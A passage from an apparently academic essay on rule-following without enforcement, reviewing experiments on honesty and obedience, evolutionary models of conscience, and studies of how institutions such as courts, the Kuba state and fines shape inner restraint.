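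The figure for a single offender is less certain than the others. In Gächter and colleagues' supplementary regressions, one offender in a larger group lowered obedience by three to eight points, depending on the group, but none of these estimates was individually statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A participant whose only peer broke the rule was 14 points less likely to wait, which was significant. The effect depended on the proportion of offenders people saw, not their number.

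Watching offenders also made jumping the light seem more acceptable. After seeing six of them, 42 per cent of observers thought most people would find it at least somewhat appropriate, compared with about one in ten of those who had seen nobody. Opinions of waiting hardly changed. Participants who had watched offenders were also somewhat less likely to wait when they next did the task alone. Participants did not see one another's reactions over many rounds, as neighbours do, so the 55 per cent may overstate how much restraint would survive in a group where rule-breaking had become permanently common.

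### Adding a victim and a fine

In the last experiments, the researchers restored the motives they had removed. In one version, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. In two more, jumping still cancelled the donation, and the computer also inspected some participants and took all the task earnings of anyone it caught. The table gives the percentage who waited, and the percentage of a separate sample who said they would wait in all five situations.

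| Consequence of jumping the light | Waited | Would wait whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 27 |
| The Red Cross loses a dollar | 61 | 39 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62 | 41 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78 | 57 |

The deterrence formula from the previous section predicts that purely prudent people would all jump the light in the first three versions and all wait in the last. Jumping the light gains a person about 50 cents, and getting caught loses them 85 cents. The expected loss is 8.5 cents if the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, which is far less than the gain, but it rises to 76.5 cents if the chance is 90 per cent.

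The weak threat added almost nothing and the strong threat added 16 points, so people responded to incentives roughly in line with the formula. But most of those who waited under the strong threat would probably have waited without it. Adding a term for conscience, *m*, makes the formula fit better. Anyone who feels worse about jumping the light than about losing 50 cents waits without any fine, and a weak fine changes the behaviour only of people whose *m* is just below that level. The strong threat should then have deterred everyone, even people with no conscience, yet 22 per cent still jumped the light. Some may have gambled on escaping inspection, and others may have believed that most people were breaking the rule. About 6 per cent said they would break it in every situation, perhaps out of defiance.

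Once a fine exists, the right-hand column does not measure respect for the rule, because someone who expects to lose 85 cents has a reason to wait whatever others do or think. Only the 27 per cent in the first row reflects a motive independent of both the fine and the Red Cross.

### Private dice and lost wallets

Lying for money or keeping a stranger's wallet wrongs someone, unlike jumping a red light on a screen. Economists often study lying with a method that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. A report of one to five pays that many francs, and a six pays nothing. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports from a large group should earn 2.5 francs on average, so researchers can use any excess to estimate how much the group lied. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 39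 per cent of first-time participants told the truth and about 20 per cent lied as much as they could. Many of the others lied a little, for example by claiming a four.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind in 2019 and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger stakes made little difference, though even the largest were only around 50 dollars. In the die game, a group that gave up this share would earn about 3.1 francs each instead of the maximum of five. Participants in the traffic light task gave up 48 per cent of their possible earnings.

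They then ran new experiments to separate the possible reasons and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The second motive explains why someone would claim a four when a five pays more and no one can check, since a four looks less suspicious. Some of the restraint in the die game is therefore a response to what an observer might think, although the observer cannot find out the true roll or punish anyone.

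Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested honesty outside the laboratory. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, museums and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries, telling the employee at the desk that they had found the wallet in the street. The wallets were transparent and held a grocery list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held about 13 dollars in local currency. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner.

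Across all the countries, about 40 per cent of employees wrote to the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51 per cent did when it held some. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried about 94 dollars, and the rate rose again, to 72 per cent. Prudence cannot easily explain these increases, because people had more to gain by keeping the wallet. Cohn and colleagues think that keeping a wallet with more money in it feels more like stealing, so people would feel guiltier about keeping it. Employees were also more likely to write if the wallet contained a key, which is valuable only to its owner, so they seem to have cared about the owner as well.

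A stranger had handed each employee the wallet in person, often with colleagues or cameras nearby. The researchers found little evidence that these conditions explained the result, but an employee who wanted to keep the money could not be certain that the finder would never ask about it.

### Moral wiggle room

In the traffic light, die and wallet experiments, a person who breaks the rule knows it. Other duties are vaguer, and people may use the vagueness as an excuse. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed this in 2007 with a version of the dictator game, in which the partner has no say. The dictator could take six dollars and leave the partner one, or give them both five. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

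A second version hid the partner's payoffs. The dictator could still take six dollars or five, but chance had decided in advance whether the six-dollar option left the partner with one dollar or five. The dictator could find out with one free click. Nearly half did not click. When the six-dollar option did leave the partner with one dollar, fewer than four in ten dictators chose the equal split.

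Someone who wanted the partner to do well would have clicked, because the information was free and might have shown that both players could gain from the same choice. Dictators who preferred not to know could take six dollars without knowingly harming anyone. Dana, Weber and Kuang called this freedom moral wiggle room and concluded that much apparent fairness comes from a wish not to look unfair to oneself or others. The original samples were small, but a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of people avoid such free information, and that generous behaviour falls by about 16 percentage points when people can avoid it.

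This result limits what the honesty experiments can show about rules in general. People who would not lie about a die or pocket a wallet may still leave a partner with one dollar if they have not checked what the partner will get. Inner restraint probably works best for rules with clear boundaries, where a breach has a name such as lying or theft. It is weaker when the person who gains from a breach also decides whether one has occurred. In those cases, enforcement may matter less as a threat than as a way to establish what happened, which village monitors and customary courts did in the earlier examples.

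### Stakes, habits and the experimenter

Low stakes are the most obvious reason to be cautious about these results. A participant who waited at the light gave up 50 cents. The stakes reached about 50 dollars in the honesty experiments and about 94 in the wallet experiments, and restraint did not weaken in either as the sums grew. But many of the rules that matter most forbid gains of thousands of dollars, and no experimenter has offered a large sample of ordinary people a year's salary to misreport a die roll. The thieves in Copenhagen faced greater temptations, and so did the Kuwaiti diplomats, who could avoid an hour of looking for parking every week for years.

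The participants in the traffic light experiments, who were in their mid-thirties on average, had also spent decades among teachers, employers and police who enforced rules. The results fit Bicchieri's theory of default rules, since obedience was highest among people who had not been asked to calculate what obeying would cost them. An experiment of five to seven minutes can show that people restrain themselves when no one is currently enforcing a rule, but not how that restraint arose or how long it would last.

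When Gächter and colleagues repeated the task in 2021 with 381 people, only 25 per cent waited, a result the researchers distrust. About 60 per cent of the participants appeared to be hiding their location, and 40 per cent said they had done a task like this before. Of those with experience, 15 per cent waited, compared with 32 per cent of newcomers. The experienced participants might have learned that nothing happens to rule-breakers, which on Bicchieri's theory should make them obey less. But a group of hurried workers who do many such tasks for money would show the same pattern.

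Experimenters are hard to remove from their experiments. In the traffic light task, the experimenter both stated the rule and paid the participants, and the software recorded every move. Gächter and colleagues reply that this is not a flaw, because any rule involves a demand. That is a fair answer if the question is whether people obey a stated rule without a penalty. But the task can't show whether they would obey with nobody watching, since participants knew that someone would see the data. Mechanical Turk workers might also have feared that the researcher would reject their work. The similar result in Nottingham is evidence against this, although the experimenter there knew who the students were.

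The private die roll comes closest to the ring of Gyges, because the experimenter cannot know what each participant rolled. Participants still gave up most of what they could have gained by lying. This is the clearest evidence in this section against the claim that restraint is only prudence. But the participants who lied a little, to keep up appearances, still acted as though someone might judge them.

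### How a conscience could evolve

A person who keeps rules when nobody is watching gives up gains that a calculating neighbour takes. If people who do better have more children or more imitators, conscience ought to disappear. Several models explain why it has not, and they differ in how much outside enforcement remains once conscience has spread.

Gintis (2003) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* that altruistic norms spread by "hitchhiking" on norms that benefit the person who holds them, such as washing, working hard and saving for later. Human desires evolved too slowly to suit rapidly changing societies, so children who could take on new desires from their elders did better than children who relied on the ones they were born with. But the same capacity to adopt norms for their own sake also lets people acquire norms that burden them, such as honesty towards strangers. People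 cannot easily filter these out, because they learn all kinds of norms together and rarely question more than a few. Someone may believe, for instance, that immorality causes disease as surely as dirt does.

The mathematics shows how much support a burdensome norm needs. Suppose nearly everyone holds a norm that reduces a person's number of surviving children by a share *s*. Children are equally likely to take after either parent. The wider community, through gossip, shunning, ritual, schools and churches, then converts a share *γ* of the children who did not learn the norm at home. The few people without the norm have more surviving children than others, by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), but only a share 1 − *γ* of those children stay without it. From one generation to the next, their number therefore changes by the factor

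(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *s*).

The norm is secure if this factor is less than one, so *γ* must be larger than *s*. With *s* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.3 the factor is 0.74, so people without the norm become about a quarter less common in each generation. If people also copy those who do better than themselves, *γ* must exceed *s* by a wider margin.

So outside pressure is still necessary at the end, though the effects of removing it would take a long time to appear. If the community stopped all teaching and shunning, *γ* would be zero and the factor 1.05. People without the norm, starting from 1 per cent, would need about 90 generations to become half the population. With copying as strong as the average in Gintis's simulations, they would need just over thirty. The model of acolytes and opportunists implies the same slow decline through replacement.

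Gintis also simulated 256 competing groups, in which weaker groups shrank and stronger ones replaced them. More than 85 per cent of people ended up with an altruistic norm, and harmful norms died out. The average strength of teaching outside the family rose from 30 per cent to at least 45 per cent, so in these simulations competition between groups strengthened social pressure as conscience spread.

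Some norms demand too much to survive in this way. If always cooperating reduced a person's surviving children by 40 per cent and the community converted 30 per cent of children to the norm, the norm would fail. Gintis points out that a norm of punishing shirkers could still last, because it burdens people only when someone shirks. If 2 per cent of people shirk and 80 per cent are ready to punish, punishing reduces each punisher's surviving children by about 0.02 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 1 per cent. Most people then cooperate because they fear the punishers, who act from conscience. Enforcement always remains necessary in this case, because inner commitment sustains cooperation only by sustaining punishment.

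The model is better at explaining how conscience lasts than how it began. When the capacity for conscience is rare, someone who has it will usually have children with someone who does not, and only a quarter of those children will both inherit the capacity and learn the norm. For the capacity to spread, the norm must then more than double a person's number of surviving children, unless people who hold such norms tend to marry one another or parents teach the norms unusually well.

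*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests another way people could come to keep rules unobserved. The paper argues that a calculating hunter has good reason to prefer partners who find sharing meat rewarding in itself, because such partners are reliable. People with this motive would then attract better partners. Because motives are hard to see, they would have to prove theirs through behaviour too burdensome for a cheat to copy. Other people's choices of partner take the place of sanctions in this account, and those choices would still be needed to keep impostors rare.

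Gavrilets and Richerson put conscience directly into a person's calculations. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, each simulated individual chooses whether to join in a collective effort and whether to punish free-riders, and tries to maximise a utility that combines two things. In simplified form it is

utility = (1 − *η*) × material payoff + *η* × value of following the norm.

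The inherited trait *η* runs from 0, for someone who cares only about material gain, to 1, for someone who cares only about the norm. In the four-player game, giving everything loses 12 tokens. If giving has a value of 20 under the norm, a player gives when 20*η* is greater than 12(1 − *η*). This happens when *η* is above 0.375. If free-riders also expect to lose 9 tokens in fines, giving loses only 3 tokens by comparison, and players give when *η* is above about 0.13. If the group then abolished the fines, players below 0.13 would still not give, players above 0.375 would keep giving, and those in between would stop.

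In the simulations, internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, usually to intermediate levels. A few individuals became willing to sacrifice almost anything for the group, and a few remained immune to norms. Internalisation evolved much more readily, and changed behaviour more, when groups promoted the punishment of free-riders than when they promoted only participation. This is partly because members who give willingly spare the group the burden of punishing them. Conscience and sanctions therefore evolve together. Since most individuals have intermediate values of *η*, many would respond to the loss of sanctions.

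Two of the model's assumptions make this easier than it may be in life. Punishers can catch every free-rider, and the value of following the norm does not depend on what people do. Gavrilets later dropped the second assumption. *Modelling social norms*, a 2024 review he wrote with Denis Tverskoi and Angel Sánchez, describes a model in which a person's convictions shift towards what they do, what they see others do and what an authority asks for. Suppose a player believes that giving 20 tokens is right, gives 16, sees the others give 8, and moves a tenth of the way towards each figure. His conviction falls by 0.4 and by 1.2, to 18.4 tokens. An authority that keeps asking for 20 would then begin to pull it back up. In such a model, conviction needs continued support as much as behaviour does. This follows from the equations the modellers chose and is not a finding about people.

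### When punishment misses half the offences

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, dropped the assumption that punishers catch everyone. In their simulations, members of a group choose whether to pay a cost *c* towards a benefit that the group shares. Before choosing, each member knows the probability *p* that others will see what they do. This varies at random between 0 and 1, so on average half of all actions go unseen. The group denies a share of the benefit to anyone it sees free-riding. A member cooperates if

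*p* × *B* ≥ (1 − *π*) × *c*,

where *B* is the size of a share in the last round and *π* is the member's inner commitment. Someone with *π* = 0 only compares the risk of losing a share with the price of cooperating. Someone with *π* = 1 cooperates even if certain that nobody will see.

Suppose each act of cooperation produces 3.5 times what the cooperator gives up, *c*. When everyone cooperates, a share is worth 3.5*c*, and a purely calculating member cheats only if the chance of being seen is below about 29 per cent. If others cooperate so little that a share is worth 1.25*c*, the same member cheats whenever that chance is below 80 per cent. Calculating members therefore behave better when others do, because free-riders then have a more valuable share to lose.

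Internalisers in this model follow the majority. Their commitment moves towards 1 while most of the group cooperates and towards 0 when most do not. They therefore resemble the conditional rule-followers in the traffic light experiments more than the people who waited regardless. Internalisers began as 2 per cent of the population and could die out. The researchers also ran the same simulations with unconditional cooperators in place of internalisers, for comparison.

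Internalisers always remained a minority, ranging from almost none to a third of the population. But when cooperation was neither very easy nor very hard to sustain, their presence raised it, and in most of these cases at least doubled it beyond the level that random errors alone would produce. They made the greatest difference at about 10 per cent of the population. Most of the gain came from other members, who cooperated more because cheating put a larger share at risk.

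Odouard and colleagues attribute the effect to internalisers exaggerating whatever a group is already doing. Groups with many internalisers tended towards very high or very low cooperation. Competition between groups then favoured the cooperative ones, which helped to restart cooperation after it had collapsed. Internalisers also made high cooperation last longer. In one version of the model, groups with many internalisers stayed highly cooperative from one period to the next 96 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups with few.

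When cooperation was high, internalisers kept cooperating even when unobserved, while calculating members cheated whenever they were unlikely to be caught. The internalisers therefore did worse and became rarer, and cooperation fell until their numbers could recover. Under this model, a society would always contain some people with a conscience and many without one, and the proportions would keep changing.

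Enforcement remains essential in the model, where internalisers had an effect only when the simulations included both punishment and competition between groups. Under the decision rule, if all observation ended (*p* = 0), calculating members would stop cooperating at once, whatever a share was worth. The internalisers, about a tenth of the group, would then be outnumbered by free-riders, and their own commitment would decline towards zero. This kind of conscience can cover the half of all actions that nobody sees, provided that others still watch the other half and punish free-riding there. The model has no lasting counterpart to the participants who waited at the light whatever anyone else did, because members who began with a strong, fixed disposition to cooperate unseen soon died out.

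## How institutions strengthen or weaken inner restraint

In the simulations by Odouard and colleagues, enforcement protects conscience indirectly, by keeping free-riders from outnumbering the people who have one. Courts and police might also affect conscience directly, by changing what people get used to and what parents bother to teach. Scholars disagree about whether this direct effect strengthens or weakens inner restraint.

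### Two opposed claims

The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that as states formed in early modern Europe, people gradually came to follow rules from inner habit, a change he called a civilising process. The historian Eugen Weber described how the nineteenth-century French state turned a diverse population into citizens who paid taxes and served in the army. Michel Foucault thought that people in modern societies had moved from obeying the law out of fear to obeying it because they had absorbed it as their own norm. *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) describes the mechanism these accounts share, in which people may come to see a behaviour that institutions reward as normal and feel bad when they depart from it.

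The opposite claim is that institutions weaken inner restraint by giving parents less reason to teach it. Teaching a child to dislike cheating takes time and patience, and parents gain less from the effort if police and courts will stop the child from cheating anyway. *The Scope of Cooperation* (Tabellini, 2008) models this idea mathematically, but its conclusions are more mixed.

While enforcement lasts, the two claims can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose someone would gain 20 by breaking a rule and lose 12 in his own eyes, the term *m* in the deterrence formula. Without enforcement he breaks the rule. If a state then brings in expected penalties of 15, he obeys, because 15 + 12 is more than 20. If Elias was right, *m* might rise to 22 among his descendants, who would go on obeying if the state collapsed. If parents instead taught less restraint, *m* might fall to 6. The descendants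 would still obey while the state lasted, because 15 + 6 is more than 20. But if it collapsed, they would break this rule and also lesser ones, such as a rule that forbids a gain of 10, which their ancestor kept without any police.

### A model of what parents teach

In Tabellini's model, two people meet once, and each either cooperates or cheats. The distance between them may be geographical or may represent a difference of family, religion or class. Suppose that cheating always brings 5 units more than cooperating, but cooperating also brings an inner satisfaction of 10 units when the other person is very close, and less as the distance grows. For people with what Tabellini calls good values, the satisfaction at distance *y* is 10e^(−0.1*y*). For people with bad values it fades faster, as 10e^(−0.2*y*). People cooperate when the satisfaction is greater than 5, so those with good values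 cooperate up to a distance of 6.9 and those with bad values only up to 3.5.

Each person later raises one child. A parent can increase the chance that the child turns out good, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. Parents judge the child's conduct by their own values, so bad parents make no effort. Good parents do, but teaching matters to them only in encounters where a good child would act differently from a bad one, which here means at distances between 3.5 and 6.9. At a distance of 5, for instance, a good child gives up 5 units by cooperating, and the parent values the cooperation at 6.1, so teaching brings a net benefit of 1.1. A good parent's effort is proportional to the sum of these benefits over all the encounters the parent expects the child to have.

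If village elders begin to detect a fifth of the cheating between people at distances of up to 5, and cancel the cheat's gain when they do, the expected gain from cheating falls from 5 to 4. Bad children then cooperate up to a distance of 4.6. Because bad and good children now differ in fewer encounters, good parents have less reason to teach. If encounters at all distances are equally likely, their teaching effort falls by about 43 per cent.

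If the elders do nothing and courts detect a fifth of the cheating between people at distances greater than 5, a bad child still stops cooperating at a distance of 3.5. A good child now gives up less by cooperating with strangers and does so up to 9.2. The two differ in more encounters than before, and good parents' effort rises by about 89 per cent. Law between strangers therefore encourages parents to teach good values, unlike strong enforcement among neighbours, which discourages it.

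These changes take generations to work through the population. If a fifth of children turn out good without any teaching, and the effort of good parents adds a chance of *f*, the share of good people in the next generation is

*n*′ = 0.2 + *f* × *n*.

With *f* = 0.4, the share of people with good values settles at one third. Under the elders, *f* falls to about 0.23, and the share drops to 28 per cent after one generation and then to 26. Under the courts, *f* rises to about 0.76, and the share rises to 45 per cent, then 54, and eventually 82. In this example, good values spread more slowly under good courts than they decline under good elders.

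Tabellini finds that if enforcement improves equally at every distance, good values may become more or less common, depending on the details. The claim that good enforcement makes teaching good values pointless holds most clearly in a case that the equations leave out, because Tabellini assumes that some people are always too distant for even a good person to cooperate with. If instead nobody lived farther away than a distance of 10, and the authorities caught three-quarters of all cheating, bad children would cooperate with everybody, as good children would, so a good parent would have no reason to teach good values.

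Tabellini uses southern Italy as his example of strong local enforcement. Feudalism formally ended on the mainland in 1806 and in Sicily in 1812, but the state was too weak to protect the new private property in land. The mafia and local patrons sold protection instead, and the mafia made sure that people who refused it were easy to abuse. People inside a protected circle could rely on one another but had little to fear if they cheated outsiders. Bad values can also keep enforcement weak. In Tabellini's model, when people vote on the strength of the courts, good people want them to be as strong as possible, while some bad people prefer weaker courts that let them go on cheating. A society that starts with few good people may therefore never build the courts that would produce more good people.

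### The Kuba kingdom

Lowes and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind over almost four centuries in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the early seventeenth century, an outsider named Shyaam united villages and small chieftaincies into the Kuba kingdom, which expanded to the rivers around it. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai river to the west, never formed a state. According to oral histories, the Lele and the groups at the centre of the kingdom descended from a man named Woot, and their languages have a common root. The river therefore provides a natural experiment, because it separated culturally similar people who lived under a state from those who did not.

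The Kuba state had a police force, taxes, and courts with juries. Anyone who brought a case deposited 700 cowrie shells, and a person found guilty could appeal by paying another 150. A council could veto the king's orders. The anthropologist Mary Douglas found that nobody in a Lele village could give orders and expect others to obey, and she reported more quarrels and violence among the Lele than among the Kuba.

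The researchers did fieldwork in 2013 and 2014 in Kananga, a city about 300 kilometres by road from the Kuba capital, with 80 Kuba and 419 members of neighbouring groups. All 499 participants lived under the same police and courts, so any difference between the Kuba and the others was more likely to come from their upbringing than from their surroundings.

In the first test, each participant sat alone in a tent with 30 notes of 100 francs and a die with three black and three white sides. The 3,000 francs were worth about 3.25 dollars, or two to three days' wages. Before each roll, the participant silently decided which colour stood for themselves and which for another party, such as a stranger in the city or the provincial government. They then put one note into the envelope of the party whose colour came up. Nobody else could know their choice, but honest players would give away 1,500 francs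 on average. The average was 1,002, so Kuba and non-Kuba alike must have cheated a good deal.

In the second test, each participant proposed how to divide ten notes with a partner, who could accept the division or leave both with nothing. The participant again sat alone, put the notes into two envelopes and sealed them. Some participants stole notes by leaving them out of both envelopes. Of the 80 Kuba, 8 (10.0 per cent) did so at least once in three rounds, compared with 16 of the 419 others (3.8 per cent).

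The table gives the estimated difference between Kuba and others, controlling for age, sex and year. Both amounts are out of 3,000 francs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Kuba and others in the sample | Less given away in the die test | More missing in the division test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Kuba and their neighbours | 80 and 419 | 88 (41) | 58 (25) |
| Central Kuba and Lele | 61 and 44 | 165 (71) | 140 (59) |
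| Bushong (the kingdom's core group) and Lele | 38 and 44 | 210 (81) | 151 (69) |

The differences are statistically significant but modest. In the full sample, the Kuba gave away fewer notes than their neighbours did, but the gap was less than one note out of 30. The comparison with the Lele makes the best use of the river boundary but includes only 105 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for the die test runs from about 26 to 304 francs. The difference in theft depends on very few people. If five of the eight Kuba who stole had not, the Kuba rate would have been no higher than the others'.

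Lowes and colleagues tested many other explanations. The Kuba gave about as much as other people in a game where participants could openly keep as much money as they liked, so they were not simply less generous. They trusted foreign researchers about as much, did not understand the rules any better, and were only slightly better off, if at all. The estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for colonial railways and power stations, or looked only at participants born and raised in the city of Kananga. The Kuba in that group probably acquired the tendency from their families or from other Kuba in the city, not from living in the kingdom's old territory.

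The researchers also asked which qualities people thought it especially important to teach children. Four of the 11 options concerned rule-following: obedience, responsibility, respect for others and unselfishness. People in the two groups chose 63 per cent of these four on average, but the central Kuba's share was 16 percentage points lower than the Lele's. The central Kuba also chose fewer qualities unrelated to rules, such as imagination, but that difference was about half as large and not statistically significant. The pattern fits the idea that parents do less to teach children to follow rules when an effective state enforces them.

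However, Tabellini's model explains the result only on a particular reading of Kuba history. The researchers count the state's enforcement as local because they are interested in dealings within the kingdom. But Tabellini associates courts with dealings between unrelated people, where better enforcement leads parents to put more effort into moral teaching. The Kuba kingdom had nine provinces and a supreme court, so its legal system looks more like law between strangers than like a council of village elders. The model could still fit if the state enforced rules so well at every distance that upbringing made little difference, but nobody knows how many Kuba offenders escaped punishment.

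The gap's persistence is also a problem for the model. Its parents respond to the enforcement they expect their children to face, and parents in Kananga can't expect Kuba courts to restrain theirs. In the earlier example, any shortage of good people shrinks by 60 per cent with each generation after the elders stop enforcing, so five-sixths of it would be gone after two generations. Either Kuba families pass on a way of raising children that changes more slowly than the model allows, or something other than enforcement causes the difference. The histories of the Kuba and Lele have diverged in many ways since the 1620s, and one kingdom provides only one comparison, however many people take part. Lowes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of the Kuba state had the effect, or whether other states would have the same effect.

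### Honesty in countries with more and less rule-breaking

Comparisons between countries, however, mostly suggest that good institutions strengthen inner restraint. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) gave more than 2,500 young people in 23 countries a private die test much like that of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. Participants reported more honestly in countries that scored lower on an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. Tabellini cites a similar pattern among second-generation Americans, who trust other people more if their families came from countries that had better political institutions more than a century ago.

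Gächter and Schulz took the index from 2003, when their participants were too young to have caused the corruption it measured. But the participants' parents could have both contributed to the corruption and raised them to be dishonest. Lowes and colleagues suspect a similar problem. If people with strong norms tend to build good states, honesty and good institutions will go together even if institutions weaken honesty. They point out that the estimated harm from the Kuba state is larger in the comparison with the Lele, who started from the same culture, than in the full sample, as one would expect if the groups that built states had been more rule-abiding to begin with. But the standard errors are so large that the difference between the two estimates, 88 and 165 francs, could easily be chance.

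The index also measures how widely people keep rules, which is different from how well the state enforces them. A country may have little tax evasion because the tax office is good at catching evaders, or simply because people see that others pay. The conditional theory predicts that seeing others pay will make people more honest, whatever the reason others pay. So the cross-country results may show that widespread rule-keeping supports individual restraint, while the Kuba results concern what happens when the state takes over a role that upbringing played before.

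How much countries differ may also depend on the rule. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,138 people from five countries did the task with balls and buckets. People obeyed its rule at similar rates in all five countries, 56 per cent on average. If obedience to a new and pointless rule varies little between countries, institutions may influence what people think about lying and stealing more than whether they respect rules as such.

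### Habits from a cooperative setting

An experimenter can avoid reverse causation by assigning people to institutions at random, though only for an hour or so. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people at Harvard play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 4 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, and a player who cooperated with a defector got nothing.

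In one setting, the defector in such a pair earned 5 points, and after each round there was a seven in eight chance that the same two people would play another. A player who cheated a cooperative partner gained 1 point at once but could expect to lose 3 points in each of about seven further rounds because cooperation had ended. In the other setting, the defector earned 6 points, and the chance of another round with the same partner was only one in eight. Cheating then gained 2 points and risked an average loss of only about 0.4 points. As intended, players mostly cooperated in the first setting and mostly defected in the second. The researchers gave players in the second setting more money at the start so that both groups finished with similar earnings.

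Everyone then played the dictator game with a stranger. People from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for people from the uncooperative one. They had no reason to expect anything back, so the rules of the first game must have influenced their behaviour after those rules no longer applied. In an online version with 237 Americans, the figures were 27.4 and 16.5 per cent. The recipients in that version had taken no part in the first stage, so the givers were not repaying people who had cooperated with them. In a second experiment, people from the cooperative setting were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards others.

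The setting had the most influence on people who missed at least one of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The researchers take such a mistake as a sign of relying on intuition. People who solved all three behaved much the same after either setting. This fits Bicchieri's theory of default rules. Most everyday choices are quick, so such defaults could matter a great deal outside the laboratory.

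These results support Elias, with two reservations. Peysakhovich and Rand measured generosity minutes after the first game, so it is unclear whether the habit would last until the next day. They also had no neutral group, so they cannot show whether cooperation made people more generous or defection made them more selfish. *From good institutions to good norms* comes closer to testing formal enforcement. Some participants played a repeated public goods game with a central institution that punished players, and others played it without punishment. Those who had played with punishment were more generous in a dictator game afterwards, but no more inclined to punish other people.

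This does not necessarily conflict with Fehr and Gächter's finding that contributions fell as soon as they took away the power to punish. They measured a fall from a high level within the same game, where free-riders soon gave everyone else a reason to stop contributing. The later experiment compared people with and without a history of punishment in a single decision where nobody else could free-ride. Enforcement may leave behind some goodwill that lasts through a single private choice but not through repeated losses to free-riders.

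### The day-care fine

Some penalties seem to remove restraint almost at once. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. A teacher had to stay behind when a parent was late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres cancelled the fine without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week.

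| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents were late about twice as often under the fine, and lateness stayed high after the fine ended. If the parents had been purely prudent and had known all the consequences of lateness, they would have been late less often under the fine and gone back to their old behaviour afterwards.

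Economists usually call this crowding out, meaning that an outside incentive weakens an inner motive. On this explanation, parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but once lateness had a price, they treated it as a service they could buy. They still saw it as a service when the price dropped to zero.

The explanation Gneezy and Rustichini put first does not require conscience. The contract specified no penalty for lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a mother could gain 20 shekels' worth of time by staying longer at work, but feared a one in a hundred chance that the centre would expel her child, a loss she valued at 3,000 shekels. She came on time because the expected loss of 30 shekels exceeded the gain. The notice of a 10-shekel fine then gave her reason to believe that nothing worse would happen, so she started to come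 late. After the centres cancelled the fine, she had even less to fear. The gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks fits this account, because parents could have been testing whether anything worse would follow.

Both explanations predict the same figures, so the study shows that a small penalty can undo restraint but not that the restraint was inner. Fines do not generally have this effect. Diplomats in New York almost stopped parking illegally when the city began to remove their plates. In the traffic light task, a weak threat of a fine barely changed obedience. Participants in that task already had an explicit rule, so a small fine was less likely to make them think the rule was negotiable. In a 2012 review of fifty experiments, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes found that incentives sometimes weakened people's social motives and, less often, strengthened them.

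How people interpret a penalty may therefore matter as much as its size. A monitor who demands a bottle of sake in front of the whole village makes clear that the offender did wrong and that others are keeping the rule. Adding 10 shekels to a late parent's monthly day-care bill conveys neither message. On the conditional theory, the village penalty should support restraint even when it is small, while the day-care fine could reduce restraint by suggesting that many parents are late and that nobody minds much.

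### Gods who watch

Belief in a god who sees and punishes wrongdoing has features of both enforcement and inner restraint. In the deterrence formula, a believer who steals from an empty house still faces a high *p*, and *F* may include illness, misfortune or hell. The believer obeys to avoid a sanction, which is prudence rather than internalisation. But no living person has to detect the theft, so the restraint would remain if the police disappeared, and perhaps even if the believer had the ring of Gyges.

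Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) looked for such an effect among 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Fiji, with religions that included Christianity, Hinduism and local traditions. In a private die game much like the one Lowes and colleagues used, each participant divided 30 coins between a distant stranger of the same religion and either themselves or someone local. People who thought their god knew more about human thoughts and actions, and punished more, gave more coins to the distant stranger. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so people who were fair for other reasons might also have described their god as stricter. The game also provides little evidence about how believers treat people of other religions.

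Ara Norenzayan, Joseph Henrich and others have argued that belief in moralising gods helped societies to grow, because people who feared the same god could deal honestly with strangers before there were courts to make them. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues challenged this in 2019. Using historical records of 414 societies, they found that belief in moralising gods usually appeared after a society had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that the result depended on how Whitehouse's team had treated missing data. The team had counted many early societies as having no moralising gods when no evidence of their religious beliefs survives. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021 but reached a similar conclusion in a later analysis.

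A 2015 study of Austronesian societies by Joseph Watts and colleagues falls between the two positions. They found that belief in supernatural punishment in a broad sense, such as by ancestral spirits when someone breaks a taboo, tended to come before political complexity, while belief in a supreme moralising god did not. Early societies may therefore have relied on fear of supernatural punishment well before they had a god concerned with all of morality. If moralising gods came later, they may have helped hold states together without helping to create them.

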